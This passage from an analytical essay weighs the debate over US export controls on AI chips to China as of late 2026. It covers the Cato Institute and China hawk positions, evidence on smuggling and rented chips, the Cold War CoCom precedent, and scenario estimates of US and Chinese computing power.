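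Bargaining began the week of the rescission, when Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including plans for an enormous data center campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would normally have allocated to an entire middle-tier country through 2027. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because the rule would have let authorized companies build beyond their country's cap. Still, the two Gulf governments had negotiated access that Poland or Switzerland could not get just by meeting a published standard.

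The prediction of 195 regimes has not come true. The November 2026 rule restored the older license requirements for China and certain other groups of countries, and added only five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick determined these five posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. US-headquartered companies can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries without a license if the exporter files reports. Most other countries face neither a cap nor a license requirement based on location.

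The new rule also addressed a gap that the rescission had left. The Diffusion Rule's certificates had barred many foreign data centers from renting out their chips for the largest training runs. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that once the Diffusion Rule was gone, no US export control would restrict such rentals, so a company could lawfully buy chips and rent them to Chinese AI developers. Since November 2026, an exporter has needed a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

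This is much narrower than a worldwide license requirement, so it is closer to what Cato had asked for. Cato could still object to the procedure, because BIS put the rule into effect before taking public comments, while the 2023 guardrails called for consulting companies first.

### The Anthropic case

Events in 2026 most directly tested Mittelsteadt's warning about controls on models, at a time when the Diffusion Rule was unenforced but had not been formally repealed. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the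 government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

Mittelsteadt was right that export controls on models could become a powerful government tool. The Anthropic case went further than the restriction he had criticized, since the Diffusion Rule's control on weights would not have stopped Anthropic from offering its models to customers over the internet. But he had expected the trouble to come from a formal license regime that grew over time, whereas the intervention against Anthropic came from an administration that had promised not to enforce that regime.

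Defenders of the Diffusion Rule can point out in reply that it had a published threshold, written exceptions and a compliance date, so a developer could work out in advance whether it needed a license. Anthropic had much less guidance in June 2026. Mittelsteadt could answer that a published rule would not have prevented the government from acting outside it. The November repeal does not prevent that either. BIS removed the control on weights, but it can still require a single company to get a license, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 and 2025.

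## Where do Cato and the China hawks disagree, and what does the evidence show?

The China hawks want Washington to restrict chips more tightly. They start from the fact that the United States and its allies can make far more AI computing power than China. Feith (2026) argued in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that computing power will probably decide the AI competition, since China already has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend. Selling China good chips would help it with the input it most lacks.

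Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and on President Biden's National Security Council, argues that China cannot easily make up the shortage itself. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview from autumn 2025, he agreed that China is very good at learning to make foreign products. But he said advanced chips are the hardest to learn to make, because the factories need the most complicated machines ever built and China cannot buy them.

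Few hawks claim that controls can hold China back forever. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply by CNAS to an op-ed, calls the controls a "strategic speed bump" and says they were never meant to stop China completely. CNAS thinks a delay is valuable because the benefits of more chips compound. It also argues that sales won't keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing has spent decades replacing American suppliers and can tell its companies what to buy.

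When China gets good chips despite the controls, the hawks blame weak enforcement. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. That may be right, but it makes the hawks' case hard to test, because they can treat a Chinese shortage as proof that controls work and Chinese success as proof that controls should be stricter.

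Cato and the China hawks mostly disagree about what the controls have achieved and what harm they have done. Both see China as a serious rival and accept some controls. Cato's scholars and hawks in Congress both objected when the Trump administration asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for licenses. Feith even said there were "some good reasons" to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

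The two countries' output depends on how many chips each makes and how powerful those chips are. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia would make about 5 million AI chips in 2025 and that Huawei, China's leading designer, would make perhaps 300,000, a figure he inferred from a press report about Huawei's plans. He thought each Nvidia chip was five or six times as powerful, so Nvidia's total output would be roughly 80 to 100 times Huawei's. Others believed Huawei could make millions of chips, while the Commerce Department estimated 200,000.

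For 2026, Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put US production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, a recent chip, and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. That makes American output between 43 and 111 times as large as Huawei's. McGuire and Feith both favor strict controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But even if Huawei made five times the higher estimate, American output would still be almost nine times as large.

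The forecasts are less reliable. In autumn 2025 McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. In an article that December, which Feith cites, he put the figure at 17.

Nvidia was strong before 2022, so a large gap does not prove that the controls caused it. Huawei's history is better evidence. According to McGuire, in 2019 the company designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, he said, and the new one was substantially worse. Huawei still knew how to design chips, so the most likely explanation for the decline is the loss of its manufacturer. This supports controls on manufacturing more than a ban on selling finished chips, because no such ban existed when Huawei lost access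 to TSMC.

Chinese companies also report a shortage. DeepSeek's founder admitted that the chip controls were the company's biggest constraint, according to the CNAS reply in The Wall Street Journal. Feith says that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints. Executives who want the controls lifted might exaggerate, but their account fits the production figures.

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. In late 2026, its best openly released models are some months behind the leading American ones. One reason the gap is smaller is that Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Another, which Feith emphasizes, is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips, but it is harder to say how much they have slowed its models, because nobody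 knows how good those models would be if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of about 660,000 would be a third of China's AI computing power. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

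Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on a large scale. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The mismatch proves little by itself, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. An ordinary server shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

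The prices are stronger evidence. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary machines but normal for AI servers. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed H200 sales can explain only a little of that, since Lincicome's estimate implied at most $1.3 billion of them through September. SemiAnalysis also says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The firm sells its data to investors and keeps many of its sources private, so outsiders cannot check that total.

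Chinese companies have also used American chips legally, by renting them in foreign data centers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was studying this practice in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, drew attention to it. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy the chips as well. According to Feith, that gap opened when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and BIS closed it only on May 31, 2026.

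Cato is right that determined buyers have found ways around the controls. But smuggled Nvidia chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the company's support, and buyers would hardly take the legal risk if Huawei's chips were good enough. The smuggling therefore weakens the argument that China can find a substitute for American chips.

### China's drive for self-sufficiency

Cato's scholars argue that the controls push China to build its own chips. The hawks reply that China was going to do so anyway. According to the CNAS reply, Xi Jinping supported efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted the company's sales. Feith lists industries in which China became dominant or self-sufficient without comparable American controls, including high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones.

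The hawks are right that China's push to build its own chip industry began before the controls, and Cato's own writing mentions Made in China 2025. But Feith's examples show only that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, not whether being cut off makes it try harder. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy an inferior Huawei chip. The controls gave Huawei customers who could no longer buy the best American chips, and a company with guaranteed customers can invest with more confidence.

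Both sides can cite Huawei's recovery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, says the company came back arguably stronger after Washington cut it off, partly by developing its own operating system. McGuire says Huawei makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. But phone chips and AI chips compete for the same scarce factory capacity, and Huawei has fallen further behind in AI chips. The controls may well have made Huawei more independent and its AI chips worse.

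Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington relaxed its controls, which suggests that the controls were not the main cause of China's policy. Feith testified that no H200s had reached China as of April 2026, four months after Trump approved the sales. He thought Chinese resistance might be part of the reason, along with the Commerce Department's conditions. Chinese companies later obtained licenses for hundreds of thousands of H200s, so Beijing has not refused American chips altogether. It seems to want enough of them to keep its AI companies competitive, but not so many that Huawei loses its market.

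### What the controls cost American companies

The best-known study of the costs is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva. It examines American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. When the controls were announced, these suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many stopped selling even to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that the suppliers moved these relationships to the United States or friendly countries.

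This is good evidence for Cato's claim that controls cost more than the banned sales, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's growth. The company's annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, while the controls tightened.

The two findings are compatible. Demand for AI chips outside China grew so quickly that Nvidia could lose much of the large Chinese market and still expand. Nvidia might have grown faster without the controls, although for much of the period it could sell nearly every advanced chip that TSMC made for it. A company that sells ordinary components to Chinese factories has no such boom to offset its lost sales. Nvidia's success shows that the controls did not cripple the American leader in AI chips, but it is weak evidence about the smaller suppliers in the New York Fed study.

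Cato's economic argument is strongest on chipmaking equipment, and Feith largely concedes the facts. He testified that Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell China large amounts of equipment and undercut American companies. Packard, who warned of this in 2022, would avoid controls that allies do not share. Feith wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would press the allies to adopt American restrictions. If they refused, the act would extend US controls to their products that use American technology.

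Feith also rejects sales in China as a measure of success. American cloud companies and AI developers compete with Chinese ones around the world, so a chip sold to Alibaba earns money for Nvidia but may help Alibaba take customers from Microsoft or Google in other countries. Cato's estimates of lost sales don't include this effect, but nobody has measured how many customers American companies would lose.

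### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried similar export controls before. From 1949 to 1994 it worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which drew up lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds three problems with CoCom that the controls on China are likely to share.

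First, the control lists grew. Officials initially tried to control only products with a clear military use. By the 1970s they were more worried about manufacturing knowledge, which is useful to almost any industry. An influential 1976 Pentagon report even favored controls on computers for ordinary businesses, on the grounds that using them would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology. American chip controls have expanded similarly since 2022, as Cato's scholars feared.

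Second, the Soviet Union got much of the technology anyway, through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries. In the most famous case, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold it advanced milling machines, and American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Third, the controls caused bitter disputes among the allies, especially when Washington tried to punish foreign companies for breaking American rules. The MATCH Act could cause similar disputes.

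CoCom did not clearly fail, though. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control program, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years. But the CIA soon found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of computer chips. According to the study, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. China's companies can, so smuggled products may help China more than they helped the Soviets.

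The CoCom comparison also has limits that favor the hawks. A few milling machines could shape propellers for years, but an AI developer needs many thousands of chips and must replace them as better ones appear, so smugglers have to keep succeeding on a large scale. ASML's most advanced lithography machines are too large and complicated to move secretly. CoCom's history is therefore a good reason to expect finished chips to leak and controls to spread, but less reason to expect China to obtain the best chipmaking machines.

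### Why the pace of AI matters

Mountain's two to five years would be a modest achievement in a rivalry that lasted four decades, but it could be a very large one in AI, depending on when the most important systems arrive. Suppose that strict controls keep China three years behind the United States for ten years, after which China makes enough good chips of its own. If AI systems capable of deciding a military or economic contest arrive in year four, the United States has them three years before China does. If they arrive in year twenty, the lead is already gone, and American companies have still lost the sales.

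Rhodium Group puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the center of the debate over controls. AI companies already use their models to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but Rhodium thinks they may soon be able to. Many hawks and the AI company Anthropic believe that the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead, and that Washington therefore has only a short time to use its advantage in chips. They add that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect the effects to come gradually, which would make a temporary delay in China's progress less valuable and Chinese self-reliance more worrying.

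The expected timing of decisive AI also affects which controls matter. China can train models immediately with the chips it buys, while a chipmaking machine may take years to add much to China's computing power. Someone who expects decisive AI within three years should therefore worry most about smuggling, rentals and H200 sales, while someone who expects it in fifteen should care more about the machines.

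Cato's October 2022 post put no value on a delay, and none of Cato's main writings on chip controls up to Lincicome's 2026 column estimates when decisive AI might arrive. In 2022 many people could reasonably treat chips like other dual-use goods and assume there was plenty of time. AI has advanced so quickly that this assumption now needs a defense. Cato's scholars could still argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly even if models improve fast, or that a short race would make China more likely to act against Taiwan.

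### The debate in December 2026

Policy has recently moved toward the hawks' position. The November rule on rented chips also applies to existing arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days or face future restrictions.

BIS issued the rule days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed's purchases. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after Trump called for his return. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that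 officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). Congressional investigations continue (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

The allegations increased the pressure on the administration, but they cannot be the whole reason for the new rule. BIS had been studying rented chips since at least August, and the House had already passed a bill to control them.

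Congress may soon tighten the controls further. In July lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Blackwell is one generation newer than the H200, which Washington still licenses case by case.

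The bill would give Congress a larger role in licensing, which Cato's scholars might welcome because they have complained about the president acting alone. But the bill's 18-month minimum is almost the opposite of Packard's proposal that a control lapse unless the government can justify keeping it.

Rhodium Group has estimated how looser and stricter controls would affect American and Chinese computing power. In its first scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In its second, Washington stops smuggling, enforces the limits on rentals and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows the estimated ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030.

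| US policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands chip production successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States had 100 units of computing power in every case, strict enforcement would cut China's total from 20 units to about 6 if its chip industry struggled, and from 33 to 20 if it did well. That is a loss of about 70 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Enforcement makes a substantial difference in both, but its benefit depends heavily on whether McGuire is right that China cannot make enough good chips.

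The estimates do not show whether strict enforcement would make Chinese chipmakers more successful, as Cato's scholars expect. If strict enforcement moved China from the left column to the right, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, so the lost sales would not have increased it. Strict enforcement would still have doubled the lead in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold, so someone who expects AI to be decisive by 2027 could favor it even if Cato is right about 2030.
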